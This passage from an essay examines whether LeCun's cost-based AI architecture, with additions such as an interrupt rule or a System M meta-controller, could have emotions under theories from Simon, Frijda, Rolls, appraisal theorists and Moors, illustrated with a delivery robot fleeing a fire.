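However, the design has no mechanism for determining when the configurator should do this. LeCun describes it as setting up the other modules "given a task to be executed", and Meta AI's summary also starts from a given task. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* says it lets the machine switch between tasks but does not specify what should cause a switch. In the corridor, the robot's task is to deliver the parcel until something gives it a different task. Simon included a noticing program for this purpose, but LeCun's design has none.

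The configurator receives input from the cost module, so a designer could make it respond to a sudden rise in cost. For pre-emption, the designer would also have to let the configurator cancel actions that the actor has already sent, a power LeCun does not give it.

The configurator could also miss the fire because of how it has set perception. In this design even a pain signal passes through perception. If the configurator has set perception to detect door numbers, the cost may not rise, and nothing would prompt the configurator to change that setting. The robot needs a path from its sensors that the configurator has not filtered, such as a wire from a thermometer to whatever triggers the interrupt.

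LeCun does not say how long a configuration lasts. Presumably it lasts until the task ends, but no rule would keep the robot trying to escape if the flames died down for a moment.

The configurator is the part of the machine least suited to resisting a deliberate veto, because it most resembles deliberate control. LeCun compares it to the brain areas that handle executive control and suggests its work may resemble self-monitoring. Sloman's tertiary emotions occur when a self-monitoring agent partly loses control of its attention. A configurator that could cancel its own emergency settings whenever it judged them unhelpful would not lose control in this way.

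### Who controls the basic drives?

If the configurator responds to danger by changing the weights on pain or heat, it is adjusting the machine's basic drives. LeCun worries that these drives, which include safety guardrails, could become hard to control, but mainly if the adjustments are complex. He thinks simply changing the weights may be appropriate.

Even simple weights can cause trouble, as the delivery robot shows. With the corridor at 2 + 5u and the detour at 4, where u is the weight on heat, the robot prefers the corridor whenever u is below 0.4. If a configurator learned to set u from delivery times, it would probably learn to keep u low, because fires are rare and a robot that ignores heat delivers a little sooner. Learning would leave the submodule that measures heat unchanged, as LeCun requires, but the measurement would no longer affect the robot's route.

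Raising a weight can also be dangerous. If the configurator multiplied the weight on heat by 100 in an emergency, the term that makes human pain unpleasant to the robot would count for little in comparison. The robot might then push someone aside to reach an exit.

A designer could prevent the first problem by keeping u at or above 0.5, which would give the corridor a cost of at least 4.5. The second problem would remain, because it depends on the ratio between the weights. A constraint against injuring people would be safer, since no other term could outweigh it.

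With LeCun's preferred alternative, a flexible critic, u could stay at 0.2 while the configurator made the critic add 2 to the cost of any plan that leads past the fire. The corridor would then cost 3 + 2 = 5, and the robot would take the detour without any change to its basic drives. But something would still have to cause the configurator to adjust the critic.

### An interrupt rule for the delivery robot

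An engineer could supply the missing trigger with an explicit rule. Suppose the configurator has set u to 0.2 to keep the robot on its errand, so the corridor costs 3 and the robot has chosen it. A thermometer connected directly to the rule measures the heat H where the robot is standing. Whenever H is above a threshold of 2, the rule makes the robot do four things:

1. Stop the current plan, including any actions that the actor has already sent.
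2. Raise u from 0.2 to 1.
3. Look for exits, and for heat along each possible route.
4. Keep these settings for ten steps.

At the start, H is 3, so the robot stops and plans again. The corridor now costs 2 + 5 = 7 and the detour still costs 4, so it takes the detour.

The robot could still end up in the fire if the engineer left out any one part of the rule.

| Part left out | What can happen |
|---|---|
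| Stopping the plan | The weight changes, but the robot carries out the actions already sent and rolls into the fire |
| Raising u | The robot stops and plans again, but the corridor still costs 3, so it sets off the same way |
| Looking for exits and heat | The robot's description of the corridor still leaves out the heat, so the corridor costs 2 |
| Keeping the settings | The flames die down briefly, u returns to 0.2 and the robot turns back towards the fire |

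The interrupt and the reconfiguration therefore depend on each other. A robot that stops will make the same choice again unless its settings change, and that change may come too late if the robot keeps going.

Ten steps is an arbitrary limit. If the fire lasts longer, the robot will resume its normal settings somewhere cool, go back to the corridor, detect the heat and retreat again. In Frijda's theory, an emotional aim lasts until the agent achieves it or gives it up. A better rule would keep the emergency settings until the robot had reached an exit or confirmed that the fire was out.

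LeCun might object to a rule of this kind. He describes programming a behaviour to start under specific conditions as one way to specify how an agent behaves, but he prefers to give the agent an objective, because this is simpler to engineer and a programmed behaviour can fail when conditions change. In a bakery, for example, the robot's rule would stop it at every oven.

This is a good objection to a rule that prescribes movements, such as "roll back two metres", but the delivery robot's rule mostly changes its settings and leaves the planner to choose the route. If the parcel is an urgently needed defibrillator, the corridor still has the lower cost when u is 1, so the robot will stop, reconsider and then go past the fire. In this respect the rule resembles emotions as Frijda and Scarantino describe them, which set an aim but leave the agent some choice of means.

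The defibrillator example also shows that the rule provides little resistance to veto. It forces the robot to think again, but the robot can still decide to continue. The engineer would also have to prevent the configurator from turning the rule off.

### System M

Dupoux and colleagues wanted to explain how a machine could learn without engineers managing every stage. They distinguish System A, which learns by observing, as an infant learns to recognise faces, from System B, which learns by acting, as a child learns to walk. In current AI, engineers decide when a model should learn in each way and with what data. A third system, System M, would make these decisions inside the machine.

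They compare System M to the control plane of a computer network, which directs traffic but does not process the data itself. System M similarly does not process raw images or motor commands. It monitors a small set of summary signals and responds by switching the other parts. In symbols it is a policy

π(aᵐ | sᵐ)

where sᵐ stands for the signals and aᵐ for the switching action. System M can connect or disconnect the inputs and outputs of each part, or turn a part on or off. It can also give a part a target or an internal reward, or retrieve memories for it to learn from.

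There are three types of signal. Epistemic signals, such as prediction error and confidence, come from monitoring the agent's own processing. Species-specific signals come from built-in detectors for important things in the environment, such as a looming object or a steep drop. Somatic signals come from the body and include pain, arousal and energy level.

Dupoux and colleagues propose hard-wiring System M. It would follow a table that determines when to explore, plan or act, and learning would not change this table during the agent's life. They suggest finding the table by a process like evolution, in which a computer simulates whole lifetimes, scores each one and adjusts the initial design. The designers would write only the scoring function and the simulated environments. One difficulty is that each lifetime provides only one data point, so the search might need millions of lifetimes.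 If one in 10,000 included a fire, a million would contain about 100 fires, which might be too few for a good response to fire to evolve.

Their appendix lists signals that affect attention, learning or control in people and animals. These are the entries most relevant to emotion:

| Signal | Type | Reported effects |
|---|---|---|
| Threats, such as looming objects or snake-like shapes | Species-specific | Draw attention, strengthen learning, cause freezing and high vigilance |
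| Unexpected outcomes | Epistemic | Draw attention, strengthen learning, shift behaviour towards exploration |
| Pain | Somatic | Interrupts plans, causes reactive actions followed by replay of events, allows learning from one experience |
| Hunger | Somatic | Increases exploration and goal-directed behaviour, makes food easier to detect |
| Stress | Somatic | At low levels, promotes mental simulation and exploration; at high levels, promotes reactive behaviour and use of known options |

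According to the 2026 entry on pain, pain "interrupts all goal-directed plans". In LeCun's very different 2022 account, pain was a high intrinsic cost, and the planner looked for actions that would lower it. The two accounts are compatible, since the same pain detector could send a value to the cost module and a signal to System M. But the interruption described in 2026 would satisfy Simon, whereas in the 2022 account pain could directly alter behaviour only when the machine next made a plan.

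The table describes people and animals, and Dupoux and colleagues say only that its signals could inspire the design of controllers for machines, so it does not show that LeCun had changed his theory of emotion. Their paper is about learning and contains no account of what emotions are. It comes closest in a passage on ethics, where they write that a machine that processed bodily signals in ways "functionally analogous to pain or fear" would raise unresolved questions about its moral status.

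The evidence behind the entries also varies in quality. For threats, Dupoux and colleagues cite, among others, Yilmaz and Meister's experiment, in which mice clearly abandoned what they were doing. The entry on pain goes further than the experiments support, since people in pain usually continue with a mental task. The entry on stress cites Schwabe and Wolf's 2009 experiment, whose result Smeets and colleagues failed to reproduce. An engineer who copied that entry could build a robot that stops planning whenever it is under great stress, though there is little reason to think that people work this way.

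### What System M would add

System M comes closer than the configurator to what the control theories require. Its built-in detectors could pick up a threat unrelated to the current task. Most of its signals are also simple to compute. For example, Dupoux and colleagues explain infants' preference for faces as little more than a preference for a dark T-shape on a white background. Detectors this crude would make mistakes, as Sloman expected his alarm to, but they would be fast.

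A signal could make System M disconnect the current plan, which would provide pre-emption, and give the world model a new input, which would capture attention. System M's main purpose is to switch many parts together, so it could also reconfigure the agent. However, the modes Dupoux and colleagues describe mostly concern how the agent learns and whether it plans. Preparing to flee and preparing to fight might both count as "reactive", although they call for different settings. System M would have to distinguish them through the targets and rewards it gives the other parts.

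It is not clear where the detectors would be. System M does not process raw sensory data, so some other part would have to run them. System M also selects which inputs the agent attends to, so it could cut off its own warnings unless the detectors received data before this selection. Dupoux and colleagues leave fully specifying the circuits and signals to later work.

Whether System M provides persistence depends on details that are still unsettled. If its response depends only on the current signals, an emergency mode will end as soon as the danger signal stops. The mode could last longer if the signals included the agent's present mode, or something like arousal that fades slowly, as the brain activity did in Kauvar and colleagues' air-puff experiment.

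System M's changes are harder to veto than the configurator's. Learning cannot change System M's rules, and if pain disconnects the planner from the motors, the planner can't stop the robot from running by concluding that it should stand still. A robot built this way could behave like Scarantino's Regular Matt in front of the tiger. Dupoux and colleagues also suggest that, for safety, people may need to be able to audit, constrain or intervene in System M. The robot's reactions would still resist its own decisions, because the override would belong to someone else.

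Nobody has built the machine described here. Dupoux and colleagues call their proposal a blueprint and think broad, fully autonomous learning is probably decades away. *TFGN* (2026) reports the first version of the framework at the scale of a large language model. Its meta-controller reads the network's internal state and controls which training updates take effect. This is a kind of meta-control, but it regulates learning and does not make an agent drop one activity for a more urgent one.

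Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, argues that the tests Dupoux and colleagues propose could not show whether a machine had the mechanisms they describe. One test compares how many attempts people and machines need to learn a new video game, but a machine could match people by a completely different method. Kalaitzidis is writing about learning, but the same difficulty applies to emotion. A robot that leaves a burning corridor may have an interrupt, or it may make new plans very often.

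### Would the emotion be in the cost, the controller or the loop between them?

Suppose an engineer gives the delivery robot a cost module, a controller like System M and an interrupt rule. When the robot detects a fire, it abandons its delivery and concentrates on escaping. If this counts as fear, which part of the robot is the fear in?

In 2022 LeCun attributed machine emotions to the cost module, and he did not mention the configurator in his passage on emotion. He wrote that the emotions would be "the product of" an intrinsic cost or of anticipation by the critic, which leaves open whether an emotion is the cost itself or something the cost causes. His later remarks are less specific. According to The Decoder, he believes that future systems will need emotions to set goals and understand consequences. In his design the critic anticipates consequences, but the configurator sets subgoals.

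Other researchers have put emotion in the controller. In *Emotions, diffusive emotional control and the motivational problem for autonomous cognitive systems*, Gros (2009) links emotions to neuromodulators, brain chemicals that also regulate how an animal learns. He distinguishes emotional drives from primary survival needs, so LeCun's example of hunger would not count as an emotional drive.

*Artificial Emotion* (2025), a survey, describes several systems that use emotion as a control signal. In one, an "emotion selector" reorders an agent's subtasks. In another, emotion affects how a robot plans its path, and the robot's speed and completion time differed significantly from those of versions without emotion. These results show that such a signal can change behaviour, though a difference in speed need not be an improvement. The survey also describes the control signals as coming from earlier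 evaluations, so even in these systems the controller depends on evaluations made before it acts.

A controller can switch modes for reasons unrelated to emotion. System M would do this for sleep, and an engineer could start the robot's emergency mode with a test button. The robot would then stop, raise u and look for exits even though there was no fire. Oatley and Johnson-Laird might accept this as a kind of anxiety without an object, since in their theory emotion signals carry no information about a cause. But the state would not be fear of a fire, because nothing in the robot would represent one.

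The third possibility is that the emotion is the interaction between the cost and the controller. *Emotions are Recognized Patterns of Cognitive Operations in Closed Control Loops* (2025) takes this kind of view. It describes a mind as pursuing each goal through a loop that compares the outcome of an action with a target. If they differ, the loop signals the difference and the mind assigns resources to finding a better action. The paper identifies surprise with the signal, and grief with the deletion of the loop when the mind can find no way to reach even a lower target. Its title adds that the mind must recognise these patterns, which neither Simon nor Frijda required for an emotion.

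A small change to the delivery robot shows what a loop can add. Let the rule respond to the weighted heat, uH, so that the emergency mode is on whenever

uH > 0.5

In normal operation u is 0.2, so the emergency mode starts when H rises above 2.5. The mode then raises u to 1, so uH stays above 0.5 until H falls to 0.5. A fire with H = 3 would start the mode, and a radiator with H = 1 would keep it going, although a robot in normal operation would roll past the same radiator without stopping.

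The robot is now harder to calm than to frighten, even though the rule no longer has a timer. The cost module only multiplies heat by its current weight, and the controller only compares the result with a fixed threshold. The persistence comes from the connection between them, and an engineer could remove it by making the controller read H directly. Sloman's architecture produces emotions in the same way, without a module for them.

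This makes the loop the most plausible place for the robot's fear, if its fear has to do what the control theories describe. The cost makes the state a response to heat, and the controller changes what the robot does in response. But a thermostat is also a closed loop, and so is the mechanism that keeps a robot's wheels turning at a constant speed, so a loop between evaluation and control is not enough to show that a machine has an emotion.

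## Is interruption what makes a state an emotion?

The case against the cost module depends on the assumption that an emotion has to change what an agent is doing or how it is set up to act. A man sitting in his garden after lunch, pleased with how his life has gone, seems to have an emotion that interrupts nothing. If he is a real counterexample, a machine could have an emotion without an interrupt. An interrupt may also not be enough to give a robot an emotion, since a laptop interrupts its own work many times a second and nobody thinks it has emotions as a result.

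### Emotions that seem to interrupt nothing

In *Foundations of Emotion*, Tappolet (2025) raises a problem for theories that identify emotions with motives, similar to the one raised by the man's contentment. A runner may feel joy at winning a race without the joy moving her to pursue any further goal. Sadness and grief pose a different problem because they tend to make people do less.

Frijda dealt with such cases by widening his idea of action readiness. As Scarantino explains in *Motivational Theories of Emotions in Philosophy and Affective Science*, Frijda regarded joy as "free activation", a readiness to act in general, and sadness as a "null state" in which the person has stopped relating to things. Neither description fits the man in the garden very well. He isn't eager to do anything, but he hasn't withdrawn from the world either, and would be glad to have a visitor.

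Simon excluded aesthetic emotion from his theory in a footnote, while Frijda included it in his by allowing readiness for mental actions. Someone moved by a painting becomes engrossed in it, may want to own it and remembers it later. Regret is similar, since a regretful person keeps imagining having chosen differently. This reasonably answers another of Tappolet's hard cases, emotions about a past that nobody can change, though it is less obvious what relief prepares a person to think about. But readiness for mental actions doesn't support the claim that emotions interrupt, because a woman who came to a concert to listen isn't interrupted when the music holds her attention.

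Long-standing love is the easiest of these examples to answer. A mother may love her son for forty years and spend most of that time thinking about other things. Tappolet distinguishes a disposition to have an emotion from an occurrence of it. A woman who fears dogs is disposed to become frightened when a dog is nearby, but she is not frightened all day. The mother's love may be a disposition to feel joy when her son visits and fear when he is ill. Most theories of emotion are about occurrences, so the love need not involve constant interruption for those theories to hold. Sloman cannot use this answer so freely, because he counted grief and jealousy as emotions even when they last for months.

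### A tendency to interrupt

Frijda wrote only that states with control precedence "tend to interrupt" other activities, which suggests another reply. As with Beaudoin's perturbance, a state can have this tendency even when nothing is competing with it. If the woman at the concert tried to plan the next day's meetings, the music would probably keep drawing her back.

Taken loosely, though, this would make nearly everyone afraid of fire all the time, because they would drop what they were doing if their house began to burn. The reply must distinguish between a motive that a person already has but that is being held back, and one that they would acquire in other circumstances. The grieving surgeon has the first kind. In Sloman's terms, her longing for her father is not insistent enough to pass her attention filter during an operation. A colleague whose father is alive has no such motive, although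 he would acquire one if his father died.

The distinction works for grief and for the music, but not for contentment. The man in the garden isn't holding any motive back, and being content probably makes him harder to disturb. His state is more like one of Dörner's settings, or Oatley and Johnson-Laird's happiness mode. Contentment is therefore a good reason to deny that every emotion interrupts, but a weaker objection to the broader idea that emotions alter control.

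### Phones, laptops and itches

When someone presses a key on a laptop, the hardware signals the processor. The processor records its place in the current program, runs a short routine to handle the key and returns to where it was. A timer interrupts it in the same way at regular intervals, so the operating system can share the processor among several programs. Many machines also have a few interrupts that ordinary programs cannot block. The laptop meets both of Simon's requirements, since it detects events while doing something else and can set its current task aside.

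Defenders of the control theories can reply that an emotion also gives priority to a goal, as well as interrupting. Scarantino finds four features in Frijda's control precedence: the state tends to interrupt, tends to persist, leads the person to look for ways to achieve its aim, and prepares mind and body for that aim while blocking others. The laptop's routine for the key only interrupts. A ringing phone usually does little more than interrupt dinner, and if the caller gives up, the diners go back to their conversation. Someone waiting for a call from a hospital may be unable to do that, and most people would call this person anxious.

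An itch is a much better counterexample because it has nearly all four features. It interrupts a person's reading, makes them look for something to scratch it with, and keeps returning after they decide to ignore it. Yet most people would call it a sensation, not an emotion.

The psychologist Dalbir Bindra argued in 1969 that hunger and fear are the same kind of state, since both make an animal attend to certain things and favour certain types of action. Ira Roseman, also a psychologist, treats the difference between such states as a matter of degree. In his theory, as Scarantino describes it, hunger is an ordinary motive that a person can act on flexibly. If they see a lion while looking for food, the change in their prospects is so large and rapid that an emotion takes over. A mild itch would not count as an emotion on this view, because little is at stake, but it is hard to see why an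 unbearable one wouldn't.

The other answer is that an emotion has to be about something and evaluate it. Fear of a dog presents the dog as dangerous. An itch has a place on the skin but doesn't present anything as dangerous, offensive or lost. Making evaluation part of what an emotion is excludes the itch more cleanly than any requirement about control, and to that extent LeCun was right to start with evaluation.

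Scarantino accepts that emotions involve evaluation and tries to explain that evaluation in terms of control. He compares two submarines. One happens to make a cracking noise when the water pressure is too high, and the other has a device designed to sound a warning at that pressure. If both stay silent at a dangerous depth, only the second has malfunctioned. Fear of a teddy bear is also a kind of malfunction. Scarantino concludes that the mechanism behind fear has the function of responding to danger, and so represents danger. By this standard, the delivery robot's interrupt rule could also represent danger, in a modest way, because an engineer designed it to respond to dangerous heat.

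### Emotion as a judgement or perception of value

Many philosophers identify emotion with evaluation itself. Martha Nussbaum and Robert Solomon have defended judgement theories, on which being angry with someone is judging that they have done wrong, and being afraid of something is judging that it is dangerous. These theories easily explain what an emotion is about, but they have more trouble explaining "recalcitrant" emotions, which persist against a person's better judgement. Someone who is afraid of a spider they know to be harmless would have to judge it both dangerous and not dangerous. Tappolet points out that this contradiction would be a more serious kind of irrationality than such a person seems to show. Judgement theories also seem to imply that fear requires a concept of danger, which mice and babies may lack.

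According to perceptual theories, fear is an experience of something as dangerous. A perception can conflict with a person's beliefs, as in a visual illusion, and a person can perceive something without having the concept of it. Scarantino objects that a lion tamer can perceive a lion as dangerous without being motivated to avoid it. Defenders of perceptual theories can reply that emotions affect decisions by making things like danger more noticeable. On this view, emotions influence action, but neither a particular action nor an interruption is part of the emotion.

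Of the theories in philosophy, these support LeCun best, because they allow the robot to have an emotion while it goes on planning its delivery. It is less clear that a cost is the right kind of evaluation. A total cost of 7 does not distinguish danger from insult or loss. The separate terms of the intrinsic cost would help, since one measures heat and another battery charge, but none of LeCun's examples corresponds to being wronged. The cost module also scores a whole state of the world, whereas fear is about the fire in particular. An engineer could identify the fire as the cause of the high cost by calculating how much the cost would change if the flames were smaller or further away, but the machine would not necessarily represent the fire as dangerous.

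On a perceptual theory, the machine would also need to have experiences. Nobody has shown that a cost module has them, and adding a stopping rule or a meta-controller would not settle whether it does.

Carruthers's *On Valence* discusses valence, the pleasant or unpleasant aspect of a mental state, which is closer to LeCun's single number. Many researchers think valence is the common scale on which people and animals compare options when they decide intuitively. Carruthers argues that it represents how good or bad something is for the creature, and LeCun's "energy" would be a simple counterpart. However, desires, moods and bodily pains have valence as well as emotions, so a machine with valence might have only the equivalent of a bodily pain, such as a toothache, and no emotions.

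### States that rewards and punishers produce

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls's theory resembles LeCun's more closely than any of the philosophical theories do. In *What are Emotional States and Their Functions?*, Rolls (2018) defines emotions as states that are elicited by rewards and punishers and have particular functions. A reward is anything that an animal will work for, and a punisher is anything that it will escape from or avoid. The sound of a bus approaching fast may elicit fear. If an expected reward fails to arrive, a person may become angry if they can do something about it and sad if they can't. If an expected punisher fails to arrive, they feel relief.

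Rolls thinks natural selection favoured this arrangement because genes can specify a goal, such as avoiding pain, while the animal learns which actions achieve it. LeCun separates goals from actions in the same way. In Rolls's account, pain and the taste of food are built-in reinforcers, like LeCun's intrinsic cost, and the animal learns the value of other things by association, as LeCun's critic does. Rolls also treats habits as less central to his definition, because an animal may carry them out "without much emotion". By that standard, LeCun's machine would have emotions mainly in Mode-2, where costs guide its choice of actions, and few in Mode-1.

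Interruption is not part of Rolls's definition, so a cost module needs no interrupt to come close to meeting it. But he distinguishes the emotional state from the evaluation that produces it. He lists several functions of the state, including keeping behaviour directed at a goal for minutes or longer after the event, preparing the body (for example, by changing the heart rate), and influencing which memories come to mind. A cost does none of this by itself, since the module just produces a new number for the next state. Relief and frustration also depend on comparing what happened with what the agent expected. LeCun's machine makes such a comparison when it trains the critic, but uses the result only for learning.

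A meta-controller such as System M would bring the machine closer to Rolls's account than a stopping rule would, because it can retrieve memories and change the agent's mode. A slowly fading danger signal could then keep the agent in that mode. A stopping rule only makes the machine act sooner on its evaluations.

In the psychologist Rainer Reisenzein's theory, emotions arise from beliefs and desires. A person is happy about something if they want it to be true and come to believe that it is, and afraid if they think something they don't want may happen. He proposes that built-in mechanisms compare new beliefs with existing beliefs and desires and produce signals, which people experience as feelings. LeCun's world model and cost module could supply rough equivalents of beliefs and desires. The machine would still need a mechanism to detect when a new prediction changes its prospects and signal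 this to its other parts. A stopping rule makes one such comparison, but only between plans.

In *Computational Modeling of Emotion*, Reisenzein, Hudlicka and colleagues (2013) propose that an artificial agent "has" emotions in a useful sense if its internal states play causal roles like those of human emotions, even if it feels nothing. They don't claim that current agents have conscious experiences. They also hold that a precise definition of emotion depends on a theory of emotion and is only as good as that theory. If they are right, we can't decide whether interruption is essential to emotion just by examining how people use the word.

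### One component among five

Appraisal theorists usually treat evaluation, which they call "appraisal", as the start of an emotion. *Appraisal Theories of Emotion* (Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues, 2013) describes an emotional episode as changes in five components: appraisal, readiness to act, bodily responses such as a faster heartbeat, behaviour and expression, and feeling. Appraisal drives changes in the other four, which can in turn alter the appraisal.

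Appraisal usually includes who or what caused an event, how certain the event is, and whether the person can do anything about it, as well as how bad it is. A noisy neighbour and a thunderstorm may keep someone awake for equally long, but only the neighbour is likely to make them angry. If a cost module gave both nights a cost of 6, the cost alone would not show what made the noise. LeCun's world model might represent that information, and the planner could use it.

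A machine with only a cost module therefore has part of one component. A stopping rule adds a change of action, and a meta-controller could add a more general readiness. None of the three designs clearly has a bodily or feeling component. Appraisal theorists disagree about how much this matters. Scarantino reports that Klaus Scherer, a leading appraisal theorist, thinks feelings usually accompany an emotion but are not strictly required. For Scherer, an emotion occurs when most of the components change together in response to something important. He does not think any mechanism has to coordinate them, so a machine could meet this condition without a central controller if its parts influenced one another in the right way.

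### Moors on decisions with high stakes

The psychologist Agnes Moors comes closest to defending a planner that runs on costs. She argues that people choose what to do in an emotional situation much as they choose anything else, by comparing the expected value of their options. If so, emotional behaviour needs no special mechanism.

Moors, in *The Integrated Theory of Emotional Behavior Follows a Radically Goal-directed Approach*, illustrates the process with an insult from a colleague.

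1. The person detects a discrepancy between the insult and a goal, which is to be respected at work.
2. This activates a second goal, to reduce the discrepancy.
3. The person has three ways to do that. They can act, perhaps by shouting, joking or walking away. They can give up the goal of being respected. Or they can reinterpret the insult, for example as a desperate cry for attention.
4. The option with the highest expected value wins. If it is an action, the person acquires a tendency to perform it.
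5. The result of the action becomes the starting point for another cycle.

These steps can happen quickly and unconsciously, so the person need not notice making a decision. In a simple version, the value of an action is

U = pV − c

where p is the chance that the action will achieve the goal, V is the value of the goal and c is the cost of the action. With invented numbers, suppose that shouting has a 60 per cent chance of restoring respect and costs 5, and that joking has a 40 per cent chance and costs 1. The person is also working on a report, and continuing with it is worth 8.

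| Value of respect | Shouting | Joking | Continuing with the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 30 | 13 | 11 | 8 |

When respect is worth 10, the person ignores the insult and keeps working. When it is worth 30, they drop the report and shout. Only the stakes have changed, but the result looks like an outburst of anger that has interrupted their work. Moors, Boddez and De Houwer explain control precedence and the "heat" of emotion this way in *The power of goal-directed processes in the causation of emotional and other actions*. They think emotions can be decisions that use the same mechanisms as other decisions, "but in which the stakes are higher".

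#### Why not a fixed response to danger?

Moors contrasts this with "stimulus-driven" theories, in which recognising a certain kind of situation activates a certain kind of response. She puts most appraisal theories in this group because they link patterns of appraisal to tendencies such as fleeing. A fixed link can produce the wrong response to a threat. Expected value explains why a person should run away from a tiger but towards their train when they hear it entering the station.

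Scarantino avoids this problem by making the link more abstract, so that danger produces only the aim of reaching safety. Moors replies that this link is almost the same as the second step of her cycle, where a discrepancy produces a goal to reduce it. Most of the explanation still has to come from the choice among actions.

She also denies that bodily changes belong to particular emotions. Running requires activity in the limbs whether a person is frightened or out jogging. This challenges the idea that fear reconfigures the body, since the changes might follow from choosing to run rather than from fear. The argument is less convincing for changes that come before any choice, such as hearing faint noises more readily when alone at night.

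#### The evidence and the exceptions

Moors and colleagues cite experiments in which apparently automatic behaviour depended on its expected effects. For instance, Brian Parkinson found that drivers' use of the horn, which might seem a simple outburst, depended on what they expected it to communicate. In some laboratory studies of aggression, people can respond to an opponent only by giving them hot sauce or a blast of noise, so the experimenter cannot tell whether they wanted to hurt the opponent or just to do something.

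In other experiments, responses seem to no longer depend on their outcomes. After long training, for example, an animal may keep pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. Moors and colleagues answer that the behaviour may still be driven by a different outcome that the experimenters didn't manipulate. This is a fair warning, but it also makes their theory hard to refute. If aggression that harms the aggressor's own interests can always serve a hidden goal, such as repairing self-esteem, almost any outburst will fit the theory. Moors and colleagues acknowledge that experimenters still need to show that expected outcomes produce the first emotional impulse and don't just correct it afterwards.

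They also allow two exceptions, in which fixed responses may take over. The first is when a person has a general goal but hasn't settled the details, as when someone driving to work follows their usual route into roadworks. The second is when there is hardly any time. The mice that ran from the dark disc within a quarter of a second could be an example, although even a very fast response might come from a decision the animal had to cut short.

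#### How far the theory helps LeCun

If Moors is right, LeCun's Mode-2 does much of what emotional behaviour requires, and the critics who ask for a special fear mechanism are asking for something people don't have either.

However, her cycle begins when the person detects a discrepancy, and a person has many goals. In the example, something had to notice the insult and compare it with the goal of being respected while the person was still writing the report. *Emotions as High-Impact Decisions* (Moors, 2026) describes several cycles that compete and form a hierarchy, and Moors and colleagues had also suggested that cycles may run in parallel. LeCun's machine has a single world model, so it can plan in only one such cycle at a time. Moors's theory needs no special way of choosing emotional actions, but it still depends on something like Simon's noticing program.

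The options in her third step would also be risky in a machine. A person may sensibly stop caring about a colleague's opinion or decide that no insult was intended, but a robot that responded to heat by giving it less importance, or by reinterpreting flames as harmless, would burn. LeCun's design prevents the robot from giving heat less importance by making the intrinsic cost unchangeable, except where the configurator can alter its weight.

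#### Fear behind glass

A visitor to a zoo recoils from a snake behind thick glass. Moors uses a similar case to show that an inherited tendency to flee from snakes can be useless in modern surroundings. The case is also a problem for her own theory, because the visitor knows that the glass is solid and gains nothing by recoiling. She could reply that the visitor still thinks there is a tiny chance of a terrible outcome. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 50,000 is an expected loss of 5, which may outweigh some embarrassment. But this reply requires the visitor to have a doubt that they would sincerely deny having.

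Scarantino takes up the point about recalcitrant emotion in *Moors' Eliminativism Cross-Examined* (2026), adding the example of people whose emotions leave them unable to decide at all. High stakes should give them more reason to choose, yet they can't. He concludes that a stimulus-driven process must be involved. *Some Reflections on the Goal-Directed Theory of Emotion* accepts that emotions involve decisions but also argues that recalcitrance requires two kinds of mechanism. In her *Author Reply* (2026), Moors maintains that goal-directed cycles explain most of what people call emotions.

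The mechanism of recalcitrance seems easier to explain with two processes than with one. A robot that kept interrupting itself over a sunset after its planner had dismissed the danger would behave like the visitor at the zoo.

Contentment is as much a problem for Moors's theory as it was for Simon's, because the man in the garden has no obvious discrepancy to reduce. *Some Reflections* also objects that her theory has trouble explaining positive emotions.

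Moors's theory leads her to the more radical conclusion that emotions are not a useful scientific category. If emotional and unemotional episodes have the same mechanism and differ only in their stakes, no exact point separates them. The philosopher Pacherie questions this step by distinguishing two types of goal-directed process. If Moors is right, LeCun's machine might do whatever people do when they are angry or afraid, but "it has emotions" would describe its high-stakes decisions rather than a special kind of state inside it.

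### Three machines under each theory

The table applies the theories to three versions of LeCun's machine. The first has only the cost module and the planner that uses it. The second adds a stopping rule, which compares the cost of continuing with the cost of switching. The third replaces the stopping rule with a meta-controller like System M.

| Theory | Cost module alone | With a stopping rule | With a meta-controller | Further requirements |
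|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupt (Simon) | No | Nearly | Yes, if it can stop a plan | An urgent need |
| Control precedence (Frijda, Scarantino) | No | Partly | Yes, if the new aim persists | For Scarantino, a mechanism whose job is to respond to danger or the like |
| Judgement of value | Possibly | No change | No change | Judgements about particular things |
| Perception of value | Possibly | No change | No change | Experience |
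| Rewards and punishers (Rolls) | Partly | Partly | Closer, if the state lasts | Preparation of the body |
| Beliefs and desires (Reisenzein) | Partly | Partly | Closer, if it signals changed prospects | Beliefs and desires, or states that work like them |
| Appraisal | Part of one component | Slightly more | Readiness as well | Bodily responses and, for many theorists, feeling |
| Goal-directed (Moors) | Close, when planning | Closer | Closer, if several goals can compete | Detection of discrepancies |

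A stopping rule makes the biggest difference under Simon's theory. It makes none under the judgement and perceptual theories, because under those, whether a machine is afraid depends only on how it evaluates the fire.

On some theories, none of the three machines could have emotions unless it could feel. William James identified emotions with feelings of bodily changes. The philosophers Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni identify emotions with feelings of the body's readiness to act. On their view, a robot that prepared to flee without feeling anything would lack fear, however well its meta-controller worked. Tappolet leaves open whether an artificial system that couldn't experience anything could have emotions.
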